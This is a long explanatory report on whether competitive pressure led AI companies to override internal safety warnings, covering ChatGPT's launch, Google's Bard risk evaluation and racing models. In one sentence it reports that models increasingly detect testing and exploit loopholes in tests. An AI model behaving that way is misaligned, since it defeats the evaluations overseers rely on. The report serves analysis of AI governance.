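# Competitive pressure and rushed AI releases after ChatGPT: the evidence that internal warnings were overridden

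## How AI products are reviewed before release, and what counts as overriding a warning

Generative AI programs produce new text, pictures, sound or video on request. They became a mass consumer product after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Google, Microsoft, Meta and several smaller firms released rival products over the following year. Employees, outside testers and business partners of these companies later said that they had raised safety concerns before a launch and that managers had gone ahead anyway. Some of these accounts are supported by documents, while others rely on anonymous sources. They also describe different actions, such as ignoring a memo or cutting a test short. Distinguishing between them requires some knowledge of how a company turns a finished model into a public product.

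The model, the part of an AI product that generates text or images, is a very large set of numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model can imitate the text or images in its training data. The models behind the big chatbots are what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, calls "general-purpose AI", meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In a second round of training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, then has it write its own, scores them, and adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because nobody writes the final product's answers in advance, a developer learns what a model will do mainly by trying it out.

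### From trained model to public product

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post the company wrote after withdrawing a faulty update, gives an unusually plain account of how the company tests a model before release. Automated tests come first and measure skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation quality. In-house experts then spend time talking to the model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations follow, then an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

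Some of OpenAI's safety evaluations are "blocking", meaning a model that fails them does not ship. In the spring of 2025 these mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to delay launches. A tester who found one of these problems therefore had to persuade someone to hold up the release.

Red teamers test a system by deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output. OpenAI has brought in outsiders to do this since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Microsoft's testers, after working on more than 100 products, still described the practice as "nascent" in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). An outside red teamer can report what went wrong in a session,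 but the company decides what to do about it, and the tester may not learn what it decided until the product is public.

Testers' findings are supposed to shape the guardrails, which are the training, filters and rules that stop a system from producing certain content. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the company tested one image generator, MAI-Image-1. The team first tested the raw model without filters and got some harmful pictures, especially from prompts written to trick it. They then turned on filters for both the requests and the finished images, ran the company's own collection of hostile prompts, added detectors for the cases that slipped through, and tested again on a public benchmark. A final review, which covered only child safety, found a small problem in that the model might draw children when a prompt merely implied them, as in "people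 jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would now block some harmless pictures. This is an example of a warning being handled as intended, though the account is Microsoft's own and gives no failure rates for the raw model.

Someone then has to record what risk remains. At Microsoft, employees answer a short set of factual questions about a planned product, and their answers determine which requirements apply. A separate team reviews uses that could affect a person's legal status, safety or human rights. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, and more than 450 reviews of these sensitive uses. These figures don't show how often reviewers stopped a product or feature.

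The written evaluation goes to an executive. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the chain of authority for catastrophic risks. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the rules. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the evidence and recommends for or against release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board of directors can reverse it. At Amazon, senior leaders read the safety report before a "go/no-go decision". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' written policies, gave Amazon 10 percent on whether it had designated people to advise and challenge management about risk, because its policy listed several reviewers but did not clearly give anyone that job.

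A great many people, then, can raise a concern, and very few can stop a launch. A red teamer, a safety researcher or a partner company normally has to convince an executive, unless the problem trips a blocking test or the partner has a contractual say. (OpenAI and Microsoft did set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's models.)

Companies usually release AI products in stages. Microsoft offered Copilot Cowork, an assistant that sends emails and books meetings, to customers in an early-access programme in March 2026 and to everyone else in June. Once a product is in use, users can also warn of problems, and stopping the release means withdrawing something people already have. Companies defend early release, a policy known as iterative deployment, by arguing that real use exposes faults no test would find. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," the Microsoft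 vice president Yusuf Mehdi told the news site Axios in February 2023. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the remark and objects to it, arguing that products should stay in the lab until developers have fully tested them and made them safe.

Mehdi's point about the limits of laboratory testing has grown stronger since. Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. That is a reason to add a cautious rollout, but it does not justify skipping the tests, and a "staged" release that reaches millions of people in its first week is hardly gradual.

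### What the law required

In 2022 and 2023, no US federal statute required developers to red-team a model, write a risk evaluation or get approval before releasing an AI product, though general consumer-protection and liability law applied to chatbots as to other products. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, published in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, described the US government as "almost entirely" at the stage of voluntary recommendations. The existing review rules were the companies' own. Microsoft had an internal Responsible AI Standard from 2019 and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. OpenAI's first written framework for catastrophic risks dates from 18 December 2023, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies.

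A manager who skipped a safety review in early 2023 typically broke a company policy or a promise to a partner, and had no regulator to notify. No public file recorded the decision, so the evidence available to outsiders comes from people who talked, leaked information, sued or admitted what they had done.

Review practices have since changed, though unevenly. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework commits the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and to hold the model back if they are not, though OpenAI still judges what is acceptable. In November 2026, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from a secure environment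 on its premises, which gives potential critics access before a launch. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management across the industry remains voluntary.

### What can happen to a warning

A warning, in the strict sense, is a specific concern about harm or misuse that an employee, tester or partner raises with someone who can act on it. General unease about the speed of AI and informal complaints to colleagues do not qualify.

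Suppose a company is about to release a homework chatbot for schoolchildren, and a tester discovers that it gives wrong doses when pupils ask about painkillers. If the company fixes the fault, it has not overridden the warning. If it does not, four outcomes are possible.

- **Overruled.** The tester's memo reaches the head of product, who reads it and launches on Monday with the fault still there. The warning reached a decision-maker, and the decision-maker released the product without fixing the problem.
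- **Bypassed.** Company rules say that the child-safety team must approve every product for schools. The head of product never sends them this one. Shipping before the product is finished, say with the medical filter still unwritten, falls under the same heading.
- **Compressed.** The child-safety team does get the chatbot, but has six days for a review it had planned to spend six weeks on.
- **Accepted with limits.** The head of product takes the memo seriously, blocks all questions about medicines, and opens the chatbot to two schools instead of two thousand.

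Only overruling a warning counts as an override in the full sense. Bypassing a review overrides the procedure, but nobody may have rejected a warning, since the people who would have given one never saw the product. A compressed review is harder to judge. A hurried team may find no problems because there were none, and a company that has automated half its tests may need less time than it did a year earlier. The time allowed should therefore be compared with the time the testers had asked for or usually got.

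A company has accepted a risk with limits, rather than overruled a warning, if the limits address the concern. For example, if a tester warns about a product's answers to pupils' questions about medicines, blocking those questions addresses the concern. A company that relies on small print advising pupils to consult a doctor has overruled the tester, however it describes the decision publicly. A launch can also fall into more than one category, for instance when reviewers still find a serious fault in a shortened review and the company releases the product without fixing it.

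### How strong the evidence is

Evidence about these decisions comes in five grades, which differ in who is speaking and what it would cost them to be wrong.

| Grade | What it consists of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted by the company | A statement in which the company concedes the fact | The company chooses the wording and what to leave out |
| Sworn in court | Testimony or a written declaration under penalty of perjury | The witness may misremember, or have a stake in the case |
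| Shown in internal documents | Emails, memos, chat messages or test results from the time | Whoever releases them picks the extracts |
| Reported from unnamed sources | A journalist's account from people whose names the reader does not get | Readers cannot judge what the source saw or wanted |
| Alleged in a lawsuit | A plaintiff's written claim, before any court has tested it | The plaintiff is stating a case and has not yet proved it |

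This ranking of evidence is rough. An email in which an executive acknowledges a tester's concern and orders the launch anyway is better evidence than a witness's memory of the same exchange three years later. Press reports vary a great deal in strength. An account from six people with direct knowledge, in a newspaper that put it to the company and printed the reply, counts for more than an account from one person who heard about a meeting. An admission is most credible when it damages the company making it. OpenAI had no obvious reason to make up its statement that it had launched an update although some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but its explanation of why it went ahead deserves more caution.

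Court filings cause the most confusion because they look official. Suppose a newspaper, citing two unnamed employees, reports that a company tested a model for only a week. A plaintiff's lawyer repeats the figure from the article in a complaint, and another newspaper then reports that "according to court documents" the tests took a week. All three texts depend on the same two employees, so if those employees were mistaken, all three are wrong.

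The reasoning can be put in terms of odds. On learning of the complaint, a reader should multiply the odds that the claim is true by the ratio

P(the complaint repeats the claim, if it is true) ÷ P(the complaint repeats the claim, if it is false).

A lawyer who relies on a published article will repeat its claim whether or not it is true, so the repetition barely changes the odds that the claim is true. A complaint adds evidence when it includes new material, such as a named witness or an internal email. The lawsuit may also force the company to hand over documents later, and those count as documentary evidence.

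### Warning, override and motive

Accounts of rushed releases often combine three claims that each need separate proof: someone gave a warning, the company overrode it, and competition was the reason. In the invented case, the tester's memo proves the warning. Proving the override also requires showing that the memo reached the head of product and that the fault was still there on launch day. Proving that competition was the reason requires further evidence of why the head of product went ahead.

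Launch timing is the usual evidence that competition led a company to override a warning, but it is weak by itself. A company that launches the day before a rival's event may be racing that rival, or it may have chosen the date because of a trade fair or the end of a financial quarter. People also override warnings because they think the tester is exaggerating, sincerely believe in iterative deployment, or trust a favourable metric over an expert's hunch. OpenAI gave the last reason for its 2025 update, which users in the A/B test had liked. The company's account does not mention rivals, so it doesn't establish whether competition influenced the decision.

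A message that names the rival and the date, or testimony from someone who was present for the decision, would be better evidence of motive. Company rules rarely require anyone to record such a motive. OpenAI's framework is a partial exception. If the company relaxes its safeguards against catastrophic misuse because a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without them, it must say so publicly. The rule does not cover moving a launch forward by a week.

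## How a rival's launch sets a release date

People inside the companies have described how executives chose the release dates for ChatGPT and several of the products that followed it. Their accounts matter because a launch date alone proves little about motive. Until November 2022, the firms with the most capable chatbots had mostly kept them from the public, and their reasons for holding back help explain why they changed course so quickly.

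### Caution before ChatGPT

In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users goaded it into calling for a race war and suggesting that Hitler was right, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later said the episode had taught the company to get serious about AI safety and ethics but had not discouraged it from pursuing chatbots. Other large companies were reluctant to release their most advanced systems, which Axios attributed to missteps like Tay.

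Meta also had two disappointing AI releases in 2022. Its chatbot BlenderBot, released in August, made racist comments, but the public mostly found it dull. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe", for example by changing the subject when a user asked about religion. In November Meta released Galactica, a tool for summarising scientific research, and withdrew it three days later after critics called its output inaccurate and sometimes biased. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a January 2023 Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, covers both releases and draws on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees.

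In August 2022, Google began letting consumers try a limited version of its chatbot, LaMDA, through an app called AI Test Kitchen, but by late January 2023 it had still not fully released LaMDA. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, told the Post that Google had planned a full release by the end of 2022. For years, employees had sent memos proposing a chat function for the search engine, but they also understood why managers hesitated. A page with one answer has less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if that answer proved harmful or plagiarised. Some staff were frustrated with the safety process because they thought Google was holding products back mainly for fear of bad publicity.

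Concern for users was only one of several reasons to wait, and the others were commercial. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, told the Post that Google had lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation. After ChatGPT, she said, managers might see a threat to their core business and decide to take the risk. She also doubted that speeding up would reduce the internal critics' influence much, because they had never had any and were invited to meetings only "if we were lucky."

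### OpenAI's two-week launch

In mid-November 2022 an OpenAI executive told staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks. This confused some of them, because the company had spent the year preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model planned for early 2023. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023), a New York Times column, attributes the change of plan to OpenAI's top executives. Some of them worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, according to people with knowledge of the company. The executives also reasoned that releasing an older model early would bring in feedback for improving the new one. Roose does not say which rivals they meant, and OpenAI declined to comment.

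Two years after the launch, members of the ChatGPT team recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that they had argued about timing. Some colleagues had just watched other companies' bots fail and wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, cast the deciding vote for an early release. He and Sam Altman, the chief executive, both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. The Verge also mentions the fear of rivals but attributes that account to the New York Times, so the claim that competition set ChatGPT's date rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources. The named participants, all of whom still worked at OpenAI, gave a reason that flatters the company more. Both reasons may have been true, since a manager who already believes in early release would see a rival's approach as another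 argument for it.

The team prepared for the launch in a hurry. It had tried a prototype on about 50 friends and relatives, and roughly one in ten used it every day. Much of the system already existed when Schulman made the final call, but nobody had tested its security weaknesses, so the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the fortnight on red teaming. The team had prepared for a small research preview, and most employees in an internal poll guessed that it would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. It attracted a million within five days. Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, told The Verge that he would not have wanted to ship right before a holiday week had he known how big the launch would be.

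Many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. The article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, as Tech Policy Press noted. OpenAI had no written framework for catastrophic risks at the time, and the unawareness of some safety staff does not prove that anyone skipped a required review. Neither Roose nor The Verge describes a specific warning about harm, and the colleagues who wanted to wait did so because they wanted a better product. The launch looks hurried, but this evidence does not show that anyone overrode an internal warning.

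OpenAI's directors did not know about ChatGPT's launch beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," said Helen Toner, a board member at the time, in a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) reported. She later repeated the claim in a sworn video deposition, which a federal jury in California watched in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit to a business (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, noted that Toner had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch happening without any communication with them.

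Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But her account agrees with what Toner had said publicly two years earlier. Musk lost the case when an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The directors were complaining that nobody had told them about the launch, which meant they could not have warned against it. Their testimony therefore establishes a gap in oversight but leaves open whether the board would have objected to the product.

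### How Google, Meta and Microsoft reacted

Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and began to fast-track many of its AI products. The New York Times, as cited by the Post, reported that Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms. This is the clearest sign that a rival's product changed how a company planned to review its own products, though the proposal does not show which reviews got shorter, or by how much. Lily Lin, a Google spokesperson, said the company continued to test its technology internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe".

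At Meta, the pressure came from employees, who shared internal memos in January 2023 urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI. The only source for this is one of those employees, who spoke to the Post. Before launching a product or publishing research, Meta's staff had to answer questions about its risks, including how outsiders might misinterpret the work. Some projects also went to public relations staff and to compliance experts, who checked them against a 2011 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. A faster process would not necessarily have been less safe, since cutting the public relations review would have saved time without harming users. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, said the company kept an eye on the efficiency of its reviews but that "the priority is to make the right decisions".

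On February 6, 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, and the next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Gordon (2023) reported in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* that Google employees complained their company had rushed the announcement to get ahead of Microsoft. In Google's promotional video, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with a discovery made by an older telescope. After Reuters reported the mistake, shares in Google's parent company fell 8 percent, losing about $100 billion in market value.

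Microsoft's demonstration contained more errors, but nobody noticed for days. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, checked Bing's answers about the clothing company Gap. Bing had given Gap's adjusted operating margin as 5.9 percent when the company's own figure was 3.9 percent, and had predicted rising sales when Gap expected a decline. Microsoft said it expected mistakes during a preview period and wanted feedback. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, had told The Verge that he hoped to make Google "come out and show that they can dance".

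Both events came before a full public release. Microsoft put Bing's users on a waiting list, and Google launched Bard about six weeks later, after two of its reviewers had tried to stop the launch. The employees' complaint therefore explains the date of Google's announcement better than the date of Bard's release. An early announcement can still put pressure on a release, because a company looks worse the longer it takes to deliver a product it has publicly promised.

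In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, warned colleagues in an internal email about the new market not to hold back over "things that can be fixed later", which he called an "absolutely fatal error". He argued that whoever released a product first would win in the long run because they had started earlier, and that a few weeks could sometimes make the difference. The New York Times saw the email and reported on it the next month, and Picciano reproduces the passage in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*. Weise and Metz (2023), two of the newspaper's reporters, later quoted another line, that speed was "even more important than ever".

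The email is an internal document from the time, so it is stronger evidence than anyone's recollection, and it connects competition with putting problems off. But Schillace wrote it a month after Microsoft had presented the new Bing, so it cannot have caused that launch. The published extracts also do not mention a particular safety concern, and "things that can be fixed later" could just as easily mean slow replies as dangerous ones. The Times concluded that Microsoft and Google had both become willing to take greater risks with their ethical guidelines. It based this on the email, evidence from 15 current and former employees of the two companies, and other internal documents. The companies replied that they had limited the first releases and built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content.

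### The "code red" of December 2025

Schillace considered Google late in 2023, but it caught up. In November 2025 it released Gemini 3 Pro, which beat OpenAI's best model on several measures. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" of his own. In a memo, he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

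OpenAI originally planned to release its next model, GPT-5.2, later in December, but pressure from competitors moved the date forward to the 9th, according to a report in The Verge that Awesome Capital (2025) reposted. The reporter's sources also said the model was ready, and he cautioned that OpenAI's dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements. OpenAI did not respond to his questions before publication. It released the model on 11 December, two days after the reported date.

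Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters on launch day that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Her statement is compatible with The Verge's account. A frontier model takes longer than ten days to build, so the code red can't have produced GPT-5.2, but it could have brought the launch forward by a week or two. A week later, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said OpenAI had declared code reds before, whenever its leaders wanted staff to set aside lesser tasks and focus on one goal (Bloomberg, 2025, *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*).

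*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*, an article from the time of the launch, reports that some employees asked to delay the release so that the company could improve the model. The article does not say who asked or which executive refused, and wanting to improve a model is not the same as warning that it is dangerous. According to Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2*, staff also worried that the company was relying more heavily on user feedback, which had made earlier versions of ChatGPT excessively agreeable. This is closer to a safety concern, but the evidence for it is second-hand. At most, the reports indicate that OpenAI moved GPT-5.2's release date and refused to delay it, and nobody has shown that the company overruled a safety warning.

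Altman later said that Gemini 3, the threat that justified the hurry, had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, and he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

In 2026 OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic produced a similar dispute over a stock-market listing. Altman clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could meet the legal obligations on a compressed timetable, and told her to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in an article carried by Inside Retail. Friar has since told advisers that the leadership agrees on timing, and Altman has said he does not want to rush. Here too, an expert doubted that a deadline could be met and was told to find a way, although the dispute concerned financial readiness rather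 than product safety.

### When an early launch pays

A simple calculation shows why a sensible executive might launch a product with a known fault. Let B be what the company gains by launching now instead of after the repair. Let p be the chance that the fault causes serious harm in the meantime, H the cost of that harm to everyone it touches, and s the share of the cost that comes back to the company through lawsuits, lost customers or a lower share price. A company that cares only about its own money launches now if

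B > s × p × H.

In an invented example, launching a month early is worth $50 million to a company, the chance of harm is 0.1, the harm would cost $1 billion, and the company would bear a fifth of it. The expected harm is 0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million, of which the company expects to pay 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million. It launches, expecting to come out $30 million ahead. Other people bear the remaining $80 million of expected harm. Even if the company's whole $50 million counts as a gain to society, society's expected net loss is $50 million.

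A rival changes the calculation by raising B, the value of releasing a month early. Suppose that without a competitor, B would be $10 million. That is less than the company's $20 million share of the harm, so it would wait and fix the fault. If a rival then announces a launch event and B rises to $50 million, the company releases the product without the fix, even though the fault is just as dangerous as before.

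In the chatbot market, B included user feedback as well as publicity. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the Post that users' reactions help to train the next version, and that OpenAI had been collecting them for two years before ChatGPT. Noam Shazeer, the founder of the chatbot company Character.AI, said that engagement rose by more than 30 percent the first time he applied user feedback to his product. A company that launches second therefore starts with a worse product and fewer customers.

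The share s differs between companies too. Google had a vast advertising business to protect, while Axios observed that start-ups had much less to lose financially and reputationally. An anonymous Google employee told the Post that people saw OpenAI as newer and more exciting, with "fewer sins to pay for". The same error could do more damage to an established company than to a newcomer, which is one explanation for why OpenAI moved first. The $100 billion fall in Google's market value might show that large companies are punished for their mistakes, or investors may equally have been reacting to the impression that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, in which case the fall gave Google a reason to hurry.

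The calculation leaves out what users gain from having the product a month sooner. If that were worth more than $50 million in the example, the early launch would be good for society after all. Nobody knows p in advance either, and defenders of iterative deployment argue that companies learn it by releasing. The formula also assumes that executives weigh probabilities, and there is some experimental evidence that people in a race do not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. Unsafe choices built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The planned comparison between those groups did not support the idea that the level of risk changed behaviour. Early momentum, the opponent's choices and the fear of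 falling behind explained more. The participants were playing a stylised game, not running companies, but the result suggests that a higher p may slow a race less than the formula implies.

For some dangers, p × H may drop out of the decision. The formula assumes that the harm won't happen if the company waits. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives its own customers bad medical advice, but not for a disaster that a rival could cause just as easily and that would harm both companies equally. Each company then faces the same danger whether it or its rival launches first, so the danger cancels out of the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this case in the race to build artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches human intellect. In that model, the competitors race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

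### A model of the whole race

Both companies are making the same launch calculation, and each one's haste increases the other's, though the calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model was not designed with consumer products in mind, but it is the standard starting point for arguments about racing and safety.

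In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety σ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The paper calls this level s, but σ avoids confusion with the share of harm above. A team's score is c − σ, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability σ and ends in disaster with probability 1 − σ. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e, for "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

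Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can profit by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same σ, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth σe to it, so the cut brings a gain of εσe/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

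σ = μ / (e × n), or complete safety if μ is at least e × n.

Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from a risky victory, while the benefit of a small cut in safety stays the same. Safety also falls when teams care more about not losing. It rises with μ, because a high μ means that skill decides the race and cutting corners helps little.

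The paper repeats the exercise for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2 and e = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when it is close. Suppose everyone can see that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. To win, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. The leader can discourage this only by keeping its own safety level down to Δ/e, where overtaking would be so dangerous that the runner-up prefers to lose. The leader can therefore take full precautions when its lead is large, but almost none when a rival is close behind. Teams that know nothing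 about capabilities cannot tell how close the race is, so they do not react when it is close.

There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams take large risks. In that case, adding teams makes the race safer if μ is high enough, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. When enmity and μ are both low, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Neither arrangement is ever safer than one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

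December 2025 resembles the bad case, because companies publish test scores for their models and OpenAI could see that Google had caught up or moved ahead. The ChatGPT launch fits less well. By Roose's account, the executives hurried because they did not know when a rival would appear. Teams in the model never have to guess when a rival will launch, because they all choose their safety levels once and one of them wins.

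Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out several features of real teams, which have fuzzy information about one another, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust step by step. For consumer chatbots, the larger omission is that the model has a single winner and a single finish. Google didn't launch first but still has a large chatbot business. A company can also repair a product after release, and customers may pay for a safer one. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a somewhat more realistic race, in which competitors need many rounds of development to finish. In each round, safe competitors give up some of their payoff and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones keep it, move faster and run a personal risk of disaster. Competitors can change course along the way, and the length of the race also matters.

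The model also assumes that a race is already under way, but a launch can start one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that a competitor who accounts for this effect may find racing against its own interest. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, but ChatGPT's history is a fair illustration. Some OpenAI executives wanted to get ahead of rivals' chatbots, and ChatGPT's launch led Google to declare an emergency and speed up its own launch.

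Newer models support one of the 2013 results and cast doubt on another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several of these models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed, which agrees with the 2013 result about the number of teams. Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The 2013 result that it is safer not to know how close a rival is applies to a single contest, whereas firms that have agreed to slow down need to see that the other is doing so.

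## Google Bard: a risk evaluation overruled

The two reviewers who tried to stop Bard worked for Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked projects against the company's AI Principles. Google published those principles in 2018. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, it set up the group the same year under Jen Gennai, after controversies such as the protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. Under the principles, as given in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), Google may go ahead with a product that carries a material risk of harm if it believes the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" and adds suitable safety constraints. The dispute over Bard is largely about who weighed the benefits against the risks and what they knew.

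The group had limited power. Most teams did not have to ask its advice, though Gennai encouraged them to consult it early. In 2022 Google moved the group into its Office of Compliance and Integrity to centralise oversight, according to the company's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, a former high-level employee, speaking anonymously, said that requests for review came in through an online form, in a system with the acronym CHAOS. By this account, reviewers had no deadline unless someone mentioned that a product was about to launch. Many of them had no background in AI, and product teams could refuse to run tests that reviewers asked for. If this is accurate, managers could easily ignore reviewers, but they also had some reason to doubt reviewers' technical judgement.

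### A hundred days and a staff test

Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz's summary of a Wired investigation. Wired spoke to more than 50 current and former employees, including Sissie Hsiao, the vice president who led the team. She recalled that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

Early prototypes had obvious faults. A former employee said one of them described anybody with an Indian name as a Bollywood actor and assumed that a Chinese man was a computer scientist. Another former employee asked for a rap about throwing car batteries into the ocean, and the chatbot added lines about tying people to the batteries so they would drown. Both stories come from Wired, as cited in Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025). According to the same article, the Responsible Innovation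 group would normally have spent months testing such a system, but Google pressed for a shorter review. Reviewers worked evenings and weekends but still could not keep up with the new models and features.

After announcing Bard in February 2023, Google's leaders asked all employees to spend a few hours testing it and rewriting its wrong answers. Roughly 80,000 people helped test it. In April, Bloomberg published some of their comments, drawing on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. One tester had called Bard "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy". An employee asked Bard how to land a plane and regularly got instructions that would have led to a crash. Another asked about scuba diving and wrote that the answers "would likely result in serious injury or death". According to Schoon's *Googlers say Bard AI is ‘useless’*, Bloomberg found that Google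 mostly ignored this feedback.

The plane and scuba reports raise safety concerns because they describe specific dangers. The "cringe-worthy" remark does not, and a company that asks tens of thousands of people to find fault with a chatbot will get some harsh comments. The word "regularly" is also important, because repeated bad answers suggest a fault that engineers could have looked for. A single one may be a fluke, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

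The best-known message, from February, read "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw it and many agreed, according to Endicott's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, another summary of the Bloomberg report. This response shows that doubts about Bard were common among the staff, but not that anyone with the power to stop the launch read the message. The formal risk evaluation the following month is a better test of how Google handled a warning, because its purpose was to inform the launch decision.

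### What happened to the evaluation

In March the two reviewers, who reported to Gennai, wrote a risk evaluation of Bard that recommended blocking its release. They were concerned that the chatbot produced false or dangerous statements, and they thought it was not ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks. The Times published this in early April, before Bloomberg's report, and Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) repeated it with a reply from Gennai.

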